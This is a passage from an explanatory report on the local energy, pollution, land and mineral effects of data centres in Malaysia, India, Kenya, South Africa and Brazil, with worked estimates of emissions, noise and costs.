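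The gas plants may have reached that level three years early. Varadhan and Tang (2026), in *Malaysia steps on gas, cuts coal use as power demand surges*, report that the peninsula's gas-fired output reached a monthly record of 5.54 TWh in April 2026, 50.5% more than a year earlier. TransitionZero's figures imply a gas fleet of about 11.5 GW, so the plants ran at roughly two-thirds of their maximum output that month. April was exceptionally hot, and a single month may not represent the whole year. But total demand was 11.5% higher than a year earlier, a much larger increase than the model assumes.

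Coal-fired output fell over the same year, from about 7.3 to 6.67 TWh. At the same typical emission rates, the power stations emitted about 8.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in April 2025 and 8.6 million in April 2026. Switching from coal to gas cut emissions per kilowatt-hour by about 8%, but growth in demand offset the reduction.

TransitionZero lists four coal plants, totalling 7.2 GW, that are due to close between 2029 and 2032. If they close, gas capacity in its model doubles from today's level to 23 GW in 2035, and fossil fuels still supply 78% of the power. The economy minister has said the country needs 9 GW more gas capacity by 2032. That would replace the closing coal plants and leave less than 2 GW for growth, but data centres have already signed for 7.1 GW.

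BMI expects Johor's data centres to take more than 90% of the peninsula's net increase in generation up to 2031. By its figures, that leaves about 2 TWh of the increase for all other customers, who would need about 7 TWh more even if their demand grew by only 1% a year.

Alternatives to gas take time. The government might replace some coal with nuclear power, though not before 2040. TransitionZero suggests importing electricity from southern Thailand or from offshore wind farms in Vietnam, but warns that the country may commit itself to long-lived gas plants before the cables for these imports are ready. The World Economic Forum's *Beyond Coal* describes gas as an interim source until such links exist. Keeping the old coal plants open would break a government commitment but need little new investment. The last coal plant is due to close by 2044.

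Zulkifli (2026), in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* ("National energy supply stable despite data centre surge"), reports that officials say there will be enough power for the next two years. No new gas plants are due before the end of 2027, so the existing ones must cover most of that period. The first of the large coal plants is due to close just after the two years end.

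### The fuel shock of 2026

War in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) supply, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest since the 2022–23 crisis, and several Asian countries burned more coal instead.

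Malaysia did the opposite because it has its own gas. Aziz (2026), in *Brace for gradual rise in electricity prices, EC warns*, reports that coal and gas made up 92% of the peninsula's energy mix in 2025. About 80% of the power sector's gas is domestic and has a price cap, and the rest is imported at market prices. Coal comes mainly from Indonesia and Australia, so Malaysia could not avoid the rise in coal prices. By May, coal cost 21.28 ringgit per million British thermal units, 11% above the base price of 19.14 (Malay Mail, 2026).

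Cheap domestic gas shielded data centres along with everyone else. According to an analyst quoted by Varadhan and Tang, it has also helped to attract them. Petronas, the national oil company, could sell the same gas abroad as LNG, so the country gives up export income when Petronas supplies power stations below the world price. It has not given up much so far. In the first months of 2026, Petronas shipped 446,000 tonnes of its own LNG to the peninsula, about three times the total for 2025, yet its exports rose by 14.6%.

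Domestic gas will protect Malaysia less in future. Efficient gas plants would burn about 8 billion cubic metres a year to generate the 43 TWh that TransitionZero assumes for data centres, nearly twice the 4.2 billion that Malaysia imported as LNG in 2024. The IEA's *Southeast Asia Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) expects the region's gas production to fall from about 210 to 175 billion cubic metres by 2035 under existing and announced policies. One analyst told Varadhan and Tang that LNG will be plentiful after 2028. If so, imports would be cheap when the data centres need them most, but Malaysia would still be exposed to future disruptions.

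### Coal plants in Mumbai

Mumbai provides the most direct evidence that data centres can help to keep coal plants running. Adani Electricity, one of the city's distributors, projected that proposed data centres would add 354 MW of demand, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mumbai's Data Center Dreams Run on Coal and Inequality*. Alongside this projection, the company asked to use the coal-fired Dahanu power station for round-the-clock supply. Tata Power also cited data centres when it petitioned the state to extend the life of its Trombay station, most of which burns coal, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Trombay power station*.

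These requests show what the companies argued, but a company that owns a power station has a financial interest in keeping it open, and growing demand is the natural reason to give a regulator. Mumbai has other reasons to keep local plants. It generates roughly 1,800 MW itself and brings in the rest over power lines, while New Kerala (2026) puts this year's peak demand at 4,642 MW. Tech Policy Press reports that an earlier peak of nearly 4,500 MW was 900 MW above those of previous summers. That increase is more than twice the demand the proposed data centres would add for Adani.

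Reaching the projected peak of 6,500 MW would take another 1,860 MW of growth. Adani's 354 MW would be about a fifth of that, although the true share for data centres is higher because other distributors serve some of them. On this evidence, data centres strengthened the case for the coal plants but were not the only cause. New transmission lines would weaken that case because the city could bring in more power from elsewhere. A Tata Power executive says in Asianet Newsable's *Tata Power unveils roadmap for Mumbai's green energy transition* that the company's dependence on coal is falling and it will reassess its strategy after 2029.

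### Kenya's steam and South Africa's shortages

Geothermal power stations run day and night, using steam from deep wells to drive turbines. Kenya has a little under 1 GW of geothermal capacity, which supplies nearly half its electricity. Microsoft and G42 planned to open the first 100 MW of their geothermal-powered data centre campus there within two years of signing final agreements. In 2026 Syed and colleagues still described the project as "under development", which could mean that construction had started or only that a plan had been signed. The announced $1 billion budget would roughly cover a 100 MW building with its power and cooling equipment, but not the AI servers to fill it.

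Kenya's electricity demand falls by about half overnight, and its geothermal stations then release some of their steam unused. The first phase could use power from that steam without adding emissions. In the evening, however, Kenya runs oil-fired plants to meet peak demand, and an extra 100 MW would make them run more unless the developers drilled new wells. A 1 GW campus would need more electricity than all the country's geothermal stations produce, so new wells would have to supply it, and Kenya's average of 95 grams would be a poor guide to the campus's emissions.

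South Africa's state utility, Eskom, had too little power to meet demand and cut customers off in rotation on more than 300 days in 2023. The cuts largely stopped only in 2024. When the cuts were worst, Eskom routinely shed 6,000 MW. A data centre that keeps drawing 140 MW during such a cut uses power equal to about 2% of the amount shed, which Eskom must withhold from other customers.

An operator can instead run diesel generators, which Syed and colleagues say emit two to three times as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as the dirtiest national grids. That looks too high, because a large generator gets 3.5 to 4 kWh from a litre of diesel and so emits about 700 grams per kWh, close to the figures for Bangladesh's grid and South Africa's coal-heavy one. Only small or lightly loaded generators emit much more, and diesel fumes near homes are probably a greater concern than the carbon dioxide.

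Electricity supply has improved since, but there are still too few power lines in the Northern, Western and Eastern Cape, the provinces with the best sun and wind. Teraco, a South African data-centre company, is building a 120 MW solar farm in the Free State instead and will send the power to its sites over Eskom's grid.

### Brazil's surplus wind and solar

Brazil often curtails wind and solar plants, which means switching them off because the grid cannot use or carry their output. Dos Santos Filho reports that renewable sources supplied 86.8% of the country's electricity in 2025, and the national grid operator sees data centres as a promising way to use part of the surplus.

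How much surplus a data centre uses depends on where it is and when the surplus occurs. If a line out of the north-east is full, wind farms behind it must shut down. A data centre in Ceará can use their power, but one in São Paulo, on the other side of the bottleneck, cannot. Curtailment is also intermittent, while the data centre's demand is constant. If wind and solar farms near the example facility were curtailed for eight hours a day, it could draw at most a third of its electricity from the surplus. The rest would come from plants that have to run more, or from water that reservoirs would otherwise have kept for later. In a dry year, Brazil relies on that water to avoid running its gas plants.

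Brazil therefore has a better case for new data centres than Malaysia or India, and the case is strongest for sites in the north-east that can slow their computing when the wind drops. Dos Santos Filho adds that Brazil still needs new transmission and studies of each connection, despite the surplus.

### Who pays for new lines and power stations

Suppose a utility spends $60 million on a substation and lines for the example facility. If the developer pays the whole bill in advance, other customers pay nothing. If the utility pays first and then charges the facility for the power it has reserved, the utility recovers the money whether or not the servers run. If it charges only for each kilowatt-hour, a facility that uses a quarter of its reservation covers a quarter of the cost, and everyone else's tariff rises to make up the difference. The choice matters a great deal in Malaysia, where data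 centres were using little more than a quarter of the capacity of their completed connections in March 2026.

Contract length also matters, because a utility recovers the cost of lines and power stations over 25 years or more, while a tenant may leave after ten. Malaysia's energy officials have raised this risk because some operators are making shorter commitments, according to Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system*.

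Data centres can also lower other customers' bills where power stations stand partly idle, as Malaysia's gas plants did in 2025, because they help pay those stations' fixed costs. Once the spare capacity runs out, the effect reverses. For example, if existing plants sell 100 units of electricity at 8 cents each and data centres need another 10 units from new plants at 12 cents each, the average price rises to about 8.4 cents. If everyone pays that average, households pay about 4.5% more, and data centres pay less than the 12 cents a unit that their extra power costs.

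Malaysia plans to separate the two groups. The Star's *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres* (2026) reports that the government had approved 117 data centres worth 385.7 billion ringgit by October 2026 and wants to keep their needs apart from those of other industries. *Malaysia bakal rangka pasaran elektrik khas pusat data menjelang 2029* ("Malaysia to design special electricity market for data centres by 2029") (Zulkifli, 2026) describes plans for a separate wholesale market for large users by 2029 or 2030. If those users have to buy from new plants at full cost, households should avoid the increase in the example. Regulators would still have to decide which customers get the cheap domestic gas, and both groups would share many of the same lines. Many of the data centres would also open before the market does. In the meantime, BMI says, new operators must show that they have their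 own power and water supplies before they connect.

Since July 2025 Malaysia has adjusted electricity tariffs for fuel costs every month instead of every six months, so changes in fuel prices reach bills sooner, according to Eco-Business' *Malaysia's electricity tariff reforms will help companies measure true cost*. The surcharge cannot exceed 3 sen (0.03 ringgit) per kilowatt-hour without Cabinet approval. At that limit the example facility would pay 26 million ringgit more a year. Households using less than 600 kWh a month, about 85% of all households, are exempt.

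Other countries divide the costs differently. In India, factories and offices generally pay more than their electricity costs to supply, which keeps prices low for farms and homes. Large customers can buy directly from a generator, but they then pay a surcharge that replaces part of this subsidy. If a state waives the surcharge to attract data centres, its distribution companies lose that income. Brazil's large consumers can also choose their supplier. Dos Santos Filho therefore rejects applying American forecasts of household tariff increases to Brazil, because they depend on how American utilities earn their profits and share the cost of new infrastructure.

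### What an annual renewable purchase changes

Many technology companies say they match their electricity use with renewable energy. They usually mean that over a year they bought as much wind and solar electricity, or certificates for as much, as their data centres used. The wind and solar farms may have generated that electricity at different times from when the data centres were using power.

If the example facility were in Malaysia, a contract for enough solar power to match its annual use of 858 million kWh would require about 575 MW of panels, because a solar farm there averages about 17% of its maximum output. The panels would produce most of their power over some ten hours a day, when the facility uses about 360 million kWh a year. The remaining 500 million kWh would come from the grid, mostly at night and mostly from coal and gas. At 660 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, generating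 that electricity would emit about 330,000 tonnes a year, although the company could report zero emissions from its electricity use.

The purchase can still reduce emissions, because at midday the farm sends its surplus to other customers and coal and gas plants burn less fuel. If the farm exists only because of the contract, this reduction could offset most of the night-time emissions. Buying certificates from a dam or solar farm that would have run anyway does not reduce emissions. Where solar power is already curtailed at midday, even a new farm may mostly add to the curtailment.

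Malaysia is also likely to have too little solar power to cover the new demand from data centres. In TransitionZero's model, all the solar farms on the peninsula produce about 13 TWh in 2029, less than a third of the 43 TWh that TransitionZero expects data centres to add to demand by 2030. If data centres claimed all of that solar power, other customers' electricity would be counted as more carbon-intensive, but total emissions would not change.

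### Homes without electricity

Syed and colleagues argue that each megawatt a data centre uses is unavailable to households, hospitals and farms. Some 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. They cite Africa Data Centres, a company that used $300 million from an American development agency to add 31.3 MW of capacity, and say the same power could serve thousands of homes, which greatly understates the number. Running at 70%, the sites would use 192 million kWh a year before cooling. At about 128 kWh per person a year, the rate behind the United Nations University's comparison, that would meet the domestic needs of 1.5 million people.

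Homes without electricity usually lack a local line, a transformer, a meter and wiring, which nobody has paid to install, so closing the data centres would not connect them. Kenya, for example, releases unused geothermal steam at night, although about a quarter of its people have no electricity connection.

Cost explains much of this. If connecting a rural home costs $1,000 and the family uses 30 kWh a month at 15 cents per kWh, the utility collects $54 a year and would need more than 18 years to recover the connection cost, even if the electricity cost nothing to supply. A data centre buys hundreds of millions of kilowatt-hours a year through one connection, and its payments could help to fund rural lines. At 10 cents per kWh, a 5% levy on the example facility's bill would raise about $4.3 million a year, enough to connect 4,300 such homes. Without such a rule, nothing requires the utility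 to spend the money on rural connections, and it might even spend its limited capital on the data centre's substation first.

Data centres compete more directly with homes that already have a connection. Bangladesh's grid reaches nearly everyone but cannot always supply them, and Syed and colleagues report that rationing is common. The country also depends on imported LNG, and the IEA reports that Bangladesh had to curb electricity use in 2026 when prices rose. If a data centre keeps running on grid power during a shortage, other customers lose supply for longer.

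## Air pollution, noise, waste water and land around the sites

When a data centre loses grid power, it can run on its own diesel generators, and people nearby breathe the exhaust. Its fans make noise all year, some cooling systems discharge salty water, and construction replaces farms or forest. Public measurements of air, noise or discharge around working sites in the Global South are hard to find, so most figures for these are calculations or come from the United States. Effects on land are better documented, through journalism, satellite images and government surveys.

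### Diesel generators on reliable and unreliable grids

Large sites need many backup generators. The planned 300 MW Pecém data centre in Brazil is to have 120, according to dos Santos Filho. In *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks* (2026), the civil-liberties group Human Rights Forum counts about 354 generators in the plans for two of the three sites of Google's project at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. These generators would have a combined capacity of 971.5 MW, with 2.5 million litres of diesel stored for them. At 3.7 kWh per litre, that fuel would run them all at full output for less than ten hours.

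On a reliable grid, generators run mainly for tests, perhaps 20 hours a year. American rules limit testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year. On an unreliable grid, generators can run far longer. If a utility cut a site off for four hours on each of 300 days, as could have happened in South Africa in 2023, they would run for 1,200 hours. The table applies both patterns to the example facility, which draws 98 MW on average. The figures are for engines that just meet the American standard for large emergency generators, about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and 0.2 grams of particles per kilowatt-hour.

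| Example facility, per year | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel burned | 0.5 million litres | 32 million litres |
| Nitrogen oxides | 13 tonnes | 750 tonnes |
| Particles | 0.4 tonnes | 24 tonnes |

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone. Fine particles get deep into the lungs, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. Filters and catalysts can remove most of both pollutants, but operators often leave them off engines they expect to run rarely.

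How much of this reaches people depends on wind, distance and the height of the exhaust. Engineers estimate it with dispersion models, the simplest of which gives the ground-level concentration *P* directly downwind:

*P* = *Q* / (π × *u* × *a* × *b*) × exp(−*H*² / 2*b*²)

*Q* is the emission rate, *u* the wind speed, *H* the height of the plume, and *a* and *b* how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically. During an outage, the example facility runs on diesel and emits about 5.4 grams of particles a second. If the wind blows at 3 metres a second and the plume is 50 metres high, and has spread 70 metres sideways and 32 metres vertically after a kilometre, the formula gives a concentration of 76 micrograms per cubic metre at that distance. For a home that is downwind a fifth of the time, this raises the annual average by 0.03 micrograms per cubic metre if the generators run for 20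 hours a year, and by 2 micrograms if they run for 1,200. The World Health Organization's annual guideline for fine particles is 5 micrograms per cubic metre.

Epidemiologists then typically assume about 8% more deaths for every extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre of long-term exposure. Among 10,000 people with 70 deaths a year, 2 extra micrograms would mean roughly one more death each year. Short peaks matter even where the grid is reliable. In the same model, if a tenth of the nitrogen oxides is nitrogen dioxide, its concentration would reach about 240 micrograms during an outage, above the one-hour guideline of 200.

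These figures are illustrative, and a real assessment would use local weather and the position of each exhaust. Health estimates for American data centres also rely on such models. Dos Santos Filho argues that critics must show data centres' actual emissions and compare them with those of hospitals, factories and shopping centres, which also have emergency generators. This is a fair demand, though few hospitals have 120 large engines in one place. Operators could help meet it by publishing their generators' running hours.

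The company's environmental plan for Adavivaram, the third Visakhapatnam site, includes 104 generators with a combined capacity of 279 MW, burning 110,000 litres of diesel an hour. Human Rights Forum cites these figures in its objection to the state's reviewers, *Adavivaram data center SEAC has no jurisdiction*. That fuel rate implies only 2.5 kWh per litre, so real consumption would probably be nearer 75,000 litres an hour. At full output, engines meeting the American standard would still emit about 56 kg of particles and 1.8 tonnes of nitrogen oxides an hour. The group says reviewers of the other two sites never properly examined the diesel engines' effect on air quality.

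### Diesel at mobile phone towers

Phone users in rural Africa and South Asia reach data centres through towers that often have no dependable grid supply. A tower with a constant load of 2 kW needs about 17,500 kWh a year. A small generator, which is inefficient at low load, might get 2.5 kWh from a litre of fuel, so it would burn 7,000 litres a year and emit about 19 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The GSMA, the mobile industry association, estimated in 2014 that about 320,000 towers worldwide had no grid connection and 700,000 had an unreliable one. If the off-grid towers ran entirely on diesel and the others used it for eight hours a day, they would together burn about 3.9 billion litres a year and emit around 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 18 times what the example facility's electricity would emit on India's grid. These figures are only a rough guide to the current scale, because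 operators have since added towers and fitted many with solar panels and batteries.

The towers' generators are small, but they may run every night beside homes, so a tower can be a larger source of diesel exhaust for the village next to it than any data centre.

### Health near the power stations

There is much stronger evidence on the health effects of coal power in India than on those of data centres. Maureen Cropper and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the country's coal-fired power stations caused about 78,000 premature deaths in 2018. Those stations generated roughly 1,000 TWh, which gives an average of about 78 deaths per TWh. At a PUE of 1.4, the example facility would use 0.86 TWh a year. With coal supplying about 70% of that electricity, the facility's share would be nearly 50 deaths a year.

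That estimate comes from models of emissions and exposure, and a national average is a poor guide to one plant. The local evidence is harder to interpret in Mumbai, where electricity companies cited data centres when they sought to keep coal plants open. Mahul, a neighbourhood close to the Trombay power station, also has oil refineries and chemical storage tanks. A 2013 hospital survey found breathing problems among most of the residents questioned, and India's environmental court later held refineries and storage companies responsible for polluting the air there. The power station may have added to the illness, but these findings don't show by how much, and data centres use only part of its electricity.

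### Noise

Most of a data centre's noise comes from the fans that blow air through its chillers and dry coolers. Transformers add a hum, and generators add noise during tests and outages. Dry cooling uses less water than evaporative cooling but usually needs more fans, so it may make a site louder.

Regulators measure noise in decibels weighted for human hearing, written dB(A). An increase of 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in sound power, which people hear as about twice as loud. In the open, sound from a compact source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Fans that produce 60 dB(A) at 100 metres would therefore produce 54 at 200 metres, 48 at 400 and 45 at about 560. With barriers or slower fans, the noise would fall to 45 dB(A) closer to the site.

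A Brazilian technical standard sets reference levels of 50 dB(A) by day and 45 at night for strictly residential areas, hospitals and schools, and cities can add their own limits. India allows 55 by day and 45 at night in residential areas. The fans in the example would exceed both countries' night limits at any home within half a kilometre.

The best-known noise readings near data centres come from Ashburn, Virginia. Dos Santos Filho examines *The Cloud Next Door* (2025), in which Ngata and colleagues reported 28.0 decibels about 60 metres from a data centre and 22.3 in a neighbourhood about 3 kilometres away. Both figures look far below Brazil's limits, but they measure something else. The researchers used a phone app that reports a time-weighted average, a measure of workers' exposure over an eight-hour shift. A shorter measurement counts as if the rest of the shift were silent:

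Reported average = actual level + 10 × log₁₀(minutes measured / 480)

The study doesn't say how long the readings lasted. If the one near the data centre lasted 15 minutes, the actual level was about 43 decibels, just under Brazil's night limit. If it lasted one minute, the level was about 55, above even the daytime limit. The difference between the two neighbourhoods is just as uncertain, because two equally noisy places would give readings 5.7 decibels apart if one reading lasted 15 minutes and the other four.

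The American agency that created the app says it is not meant for checking compliance. Brazilian inspectors must also separate the site's noise from the background and check for distinct tones, which are more annoying than steady noise at the same level. A low hum can bother people even when the dB(A) reading is modest, because dB(A) gives less weight to low frequencies. Dos Santos Filho recommends measuring noise before and after a site opens. In the Pecém case, public prosecutors have asked a court to order the publication of noise levels every six months.

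In India, most noise complaints in the press concern sites that are not yet running. India Today (2026) reports that residents of Balkum oppose a proposed Amazon data centre because of heat, noise and air quality. *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance for Google-Adani's* (Thyagarajan, 2026) reports that an appeal against the Adavivaram clearance alleges that reviewers neglected noise near homes. Measurements could test these forecasts within weeks of the sites opening.

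### Salts and chemicals in cooling water

The blowdown from a cooling tower contains the salts that came in with the supply. The example facility with a WUE of 1 withdraws 800 million litres a year and discharges 187 million, so its blowdown is about 4.3 times as salty as its supply. If the supply contains 300 milligrams of dissolved salts per litre, the blowdown contains nearly 1,300, and the site discharges 240 tonnes of salt a year.

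Draining the tower less often would discharge less water but the same 240 tonnes of salt. Ordinary sewage works don't remove dissolved salts, so the salt passes into the river or onto fields irrigated with the treated water. Water with 1,300 milligrams of salt per litre can harm sensitive crops, and the salt can build up in dry soils where little rain washes it out. A large city's sewage may dilute the salt enough to make the effect negligible, but a small treatment works in a dry town has less water to dilute it.

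Operators also add phosphates and similar compounds to the tower to prevent scale and corrosion, and chlorine or other biocides to kill bacteria, including the kind that causes Legionnaires' disease. Discharged phosphates feed algae in lakes, and biocides can harm fish and the microbes that sewage works rely on. Engineers know these effects from cooling towers at power stations, refineries and office buildings, and can safely infer them for data centres in Chennai or Santiago where the towers are the same. The harm depends on the dose and treatment at each site.

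In India, state pollution control boards regulate these discharges, according to *AI Data Centres Need Green Nod* (2026) by the news agency IANS. Even so, neighbours may struggle to trace pollution to its source. BehanBox's *‘Distributing Land Like Candy’* (2026) reports that researchers found women near data centres at Mekaguda, in Telangana state, did not distinguish the data centres from other local industries, such as chemical plants.

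Sites with dry cooling avoid most of this discharge. The plans for Tarluvada and Rambilli, two of the Visakhapatnam sites, include 172,000 litres of waste water a day. The companies would treat it and use it to flush toilets and water gardens, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. That volume is consistent with waste water from offices and toilets, and large cooling towers would produce far more.

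### Visakhapatnam: what the approved plans contain

A data centre takes up little land for the electricity it uses. The three Visakhapatnam sites cover 601 acres (243 hectares). Matching the annual electricity use of one example facility would take 575 MW of solar panels, which would cover about 1,150 hectares at two hectares per megawatt. The harm depends mostly on what was on the land before and who relied on it for a living.

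Google's partners in the $15 billion project are the Adani Group and Airtel. Companies owned by Adani hold the land. The state's environmental authority cleared the plans for Tarluvada and Rambilli in April 2026 and for Adavivaram in June. The three sites' planned grid demand totals 2,138 MW, more than double the 1 GW first announced.

The authority acknowledged that nearly 90% of the Tarluvada site falls within a reserve forest, The News Minute reports. It discounted this because a national survey map shows no forest there, and the local forest officer raised no objection. The land may have been legally a forest but used as orchards, since families had cleared parts of it for farming since the 1970s.

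The Tarluvada site is 1.53 km from the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, where leopards and pangolins live. The Adavivaram site is closer, at 860 metres according to the company's plan or 750 metres according to the appeal that Thyagarajan describes. AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026) gives the 860-metre figure in a report from Tarluvada, which makes that site sound closer to the sanctuary than it is.

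Adavivaram poses a different risk because it lies uphill from the Mudasarlova reservoir, which supplies drinking water. The appeal alleges that excavation could block seven streams that feed the reservoir and that nobody studied the catchment independently. Bare, steep construction ground can lose around 100 tonnes of soil per hectare a year. At that rate, the 65-hectare site would lose 6,500 tonnes, or about 4,000 cubic metres, if the builders did nothing to trap it. Only a study of the slopes, drains and reservoir could show whether that much soil would matter. BehanBox reports that satellite images show land being cleared at the site from February 2026, months before the company applied for clearance.

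### What Google and the state say

Google told Reuters that it would use air cooling and sound-dampening measures and be a "quiet, unobtrusive neighbour". Its regional head of infrastructure, Alexander Smith, told AFP that independent assessments, including of ecology and acoustics, take place 12 to 24 months before a project begins. Smith said in The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026) that Google chose air cooling for Visakhapatnam because the assessment there found pressure on the local watershed.

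Google's commitment to air cooling is consistent with the water figures in the plans. The plan for Adavivaram asks for only 246,000 litres of fresh water a day. Human Rights Forum calls the plan's total water figure "implausible by orders of magnitude" for a 512 MW site. That would be true of an evaporative system, which would use about 18 million litres a day to remove all the heat, but the figure is plausible with dry cooling. However, the group also found no description of any cooling system in the plan, and a critic told Mongabay-India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026) that the Tarluvada clearance doesn't state the cooling water required. So far, Google's commitment is the only direct evidence that the sites will use air cooling.

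The state government told Reuters that the data centres would use no water meant for rural or residential supply, but the approved plans for Tarluvada and Rambilli include taking 446,000 litres of fresh water a day from the state's rural water supply department. That would serve about 4,500 people at 100 litres each. It is only 0.6% of the city's daily shortfall of 70 million litres, but a few villages could notice the loss. The state also says the project is farther from the sanctuary than the law requires.

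### What residents of Tarluvada describe

Construction in Tarluvada had stripped a hillside to red earth and cut it into terraces by August 2026, when Reuters journalists visited. Pyla Kondamma, a farmer and former head of the village council, says that every wind now brings heavy dust from the hill. Nobody has published dust measurements.

In BehanBox's *‘The Data Center Has Taken Everything’*, Kondamma and a neighbour, Relli Ramakrishna, describe what they lost. Both are Dalits, members of castes long excluded from owning land. In the 1970s the state gave landless families in the village about two acres each under titles called D-pattas, which let them farm the land but not sell it. Ramakrishna says the families spent nearly a decade clearing thickets and rocks before they could grow cashews and mangoes.

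Estimates of how much Dalit land the project took range from about 110 to 200 acres. Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google's India AI hub* (2026) gives the higher figure. The breakdown in The Federal's *Why a nondescript village in Andhra is pinning its hopes* probably explains the gap. Of the 308 acres identified, 110.61 were D-patta land and 89 were "encroached", meaning that people used them without a title. Together these come to almost 200 acres, so the lower figure probably leaves out the land people farmed without a title, although they lost their fields too.

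Ummid's *Tarluvada IT Hub* (2026) reports that the state raised its base offer from 1.7 million to 2 million rupees an acre. It multiplied the base by two and a half, which brought the payment to 5 million rupees (about $50,000) an acre. Kondamma says officials then cut this to 4 million and promised a fifth of an acre elsewhere for each acre taken, a contract job for each household and a shop. Kondamma earned about 80,000 rupees an acre each year from farming, so 4 million equals 50 years of that income. Deposited at 6% interest, it would earn three times what the land did.

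Kondamma replies that five or six children must share the money and that it won't buy another farm. E.A.S. Sarma, a former senior civil servant who campaigns against the project, told Arab News that the price was less than a fifth of the market value. If so, the promised replacement plots are worth much more than the million rupees an acre that families gave up for them. But Kondamma says almost eight months after the families surrendered their land, the state had delivered none of the promised extras and paid only part of the cash. Ramakrishna says her family gave up four acres and received money for two.

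Other villagers welcomed the project. The village head said all but four or five farmers were willing to sell, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Land acquisition for Google picks up in Tarluwada*. Bali Venkatraju, who gave up 11 acres, told The Federal that incomes would double and the family's remaining land would gain value. Only farmers who keep some of their land can gain from rising prices.

Officials point to written consent from 51 holders of assigned land. Ramakrishna says an official told her that the government could reclaim the land whenever it wanted, and Kondamma gives a similar account. Their accounts are compatible with the signatures, since a family that expects to lose its land either way has good reason to sign for the money.

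These families lost farmland but kept their homes. In Mumbai, the authorities demolished Jai Bhim Nagar, a mostly Dalit settlement, in June 2024. BehanBox counts 504 homes, while the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *India data centre expansion linked to displacement of Dalit communities* describes about 650 households. The Hiranandani Group plans a data centre in the surrounding township. The timing makes a connection possible, but neither account establishes that the authorities cleared the homes for the data centre.

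## Minerals for servers and the waste they become

The families in Tarluvada lost farmland to a data centre. Mining the metals used in data centres also deprives people of land and water and harms their health, usually in another country. Data centres buy only a small part of most mines' output, so their responsibility for that damage depends on how much of each metal they use.

### What the equipment contains

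The most detailed evidence covers one component, Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which is the type of processor that does most AI work. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) reports the chemical make-up of the card, which weighs about 1.5 kg. Copper accounts for 1,374 grams, nearly all of it in the heat sink, the metal block that draws heat from the chip. The card also contains 46 grams of iron, 20 of tin, 11 of nickel, 0.04 of gold and 0.02 of cobalt. The 32 elements listed do not include tantalum, gallium or any rare earths, although the laboratory used one of its acid treatments partly to look for tantalum and gallium.

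Other equipment in a data centre does contain them. The table gives the leading producers as they have stood in recent years.

| Metal | Main use in a data centre | Leading mining countries | Leading refining countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Cables, transformers, heat sinks | Chile, DR Congo, Peru | China, DR Congo, Chile |
| Aluminium | Racks, casings, cooling equipment | Guinea, Australia, China | China, India, Russia |
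| Tantalum | Capacitors, which steady the voltage on circuit boards | DR Congo, Rwanda | China, with smaller plants elsewhere |
| Tin | Solder | China, Indonesia, Myanmar | China, Indonesia |
| Gold | Connectors | China, Russia, Australia | Switzerland, China |
| Gallium | Power converters | By-product of aluminium and zinc | China |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and hard drives | China, United States, Myanmar | China, Malaysia |
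| Lithium | Backup batteries | Australia, Chile, China | China, Chile |
| Cobalt | Some backup batteries | DR Congo, Indonesia | China, Finland |

Most of the copper is in the power equipment. A Microsoft data centre in Chicago needed about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, according to the mining company BHP. At that rate, the 100 MW example facility would need 2,700 tonnes. If the facility held only AI servers, each drawing 10.2 kW and containing eight GPUs, it would have about 78,000 GPUs. If each GPU contained as much copper as an A100, together they would contain 108 tonnes, or 4% of the total. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) identifies the manufacture of the servers' power supplies as a major source of metal depletion, alongside that of GPUs and memory.

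### Data centres' share of each metal

The usual estimates come from the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI. According to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, the IEA expects data centres to need 512,000 tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon in 2030, each about 2% of world use in 2024. The equivalent shares are 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium.

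These percentages compare data centres in 2030 with world demand in 2024. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) presents the 2% as a share of global demand that data centres could reach. If other copper use grows by 10% by 2030, the share will be nearer 1.7%. *AI Is Mining More Than Data*, in the Vermont Journal of Environmental Law, gives a higher forecast, with an increase of one million tonnes by 2030 and 3.4 million tonnes a year by 2050. Forecasts may differ partly because some include the power lines and generators built to supply data centres.

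Electricity grids use far more copper than data centres, roughly four to five million tonnes a year. Some of the grid copper serves data centres, so the categories overlap. An electric car contains 50 to 80 kg of copper, so the 20 million or so sold in 2025 used 1 to 1.6 million tonnes. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* attributes about 75% of the 2025 growth in demand for key energy minerals to the energy sector, which includes electric vehicles, grids and renewables.

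Backup batteries in data centres use little cobalt, though *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names it as a concern. Running the example facility for ten minutes takes about 17 MWh of batteries, or 20 MWh with some margin, as much as in 330 electric cars. If companies built 200 such facilities a year, their backup batteries would total 4 GWh, about 0.3% of the 1,500 GWh of batteries that the IEA says the world used in 2025. New phones take around five times as much battery capacity as those facilities would, and their batteries are rich in cobalt. Many data centres use lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt.

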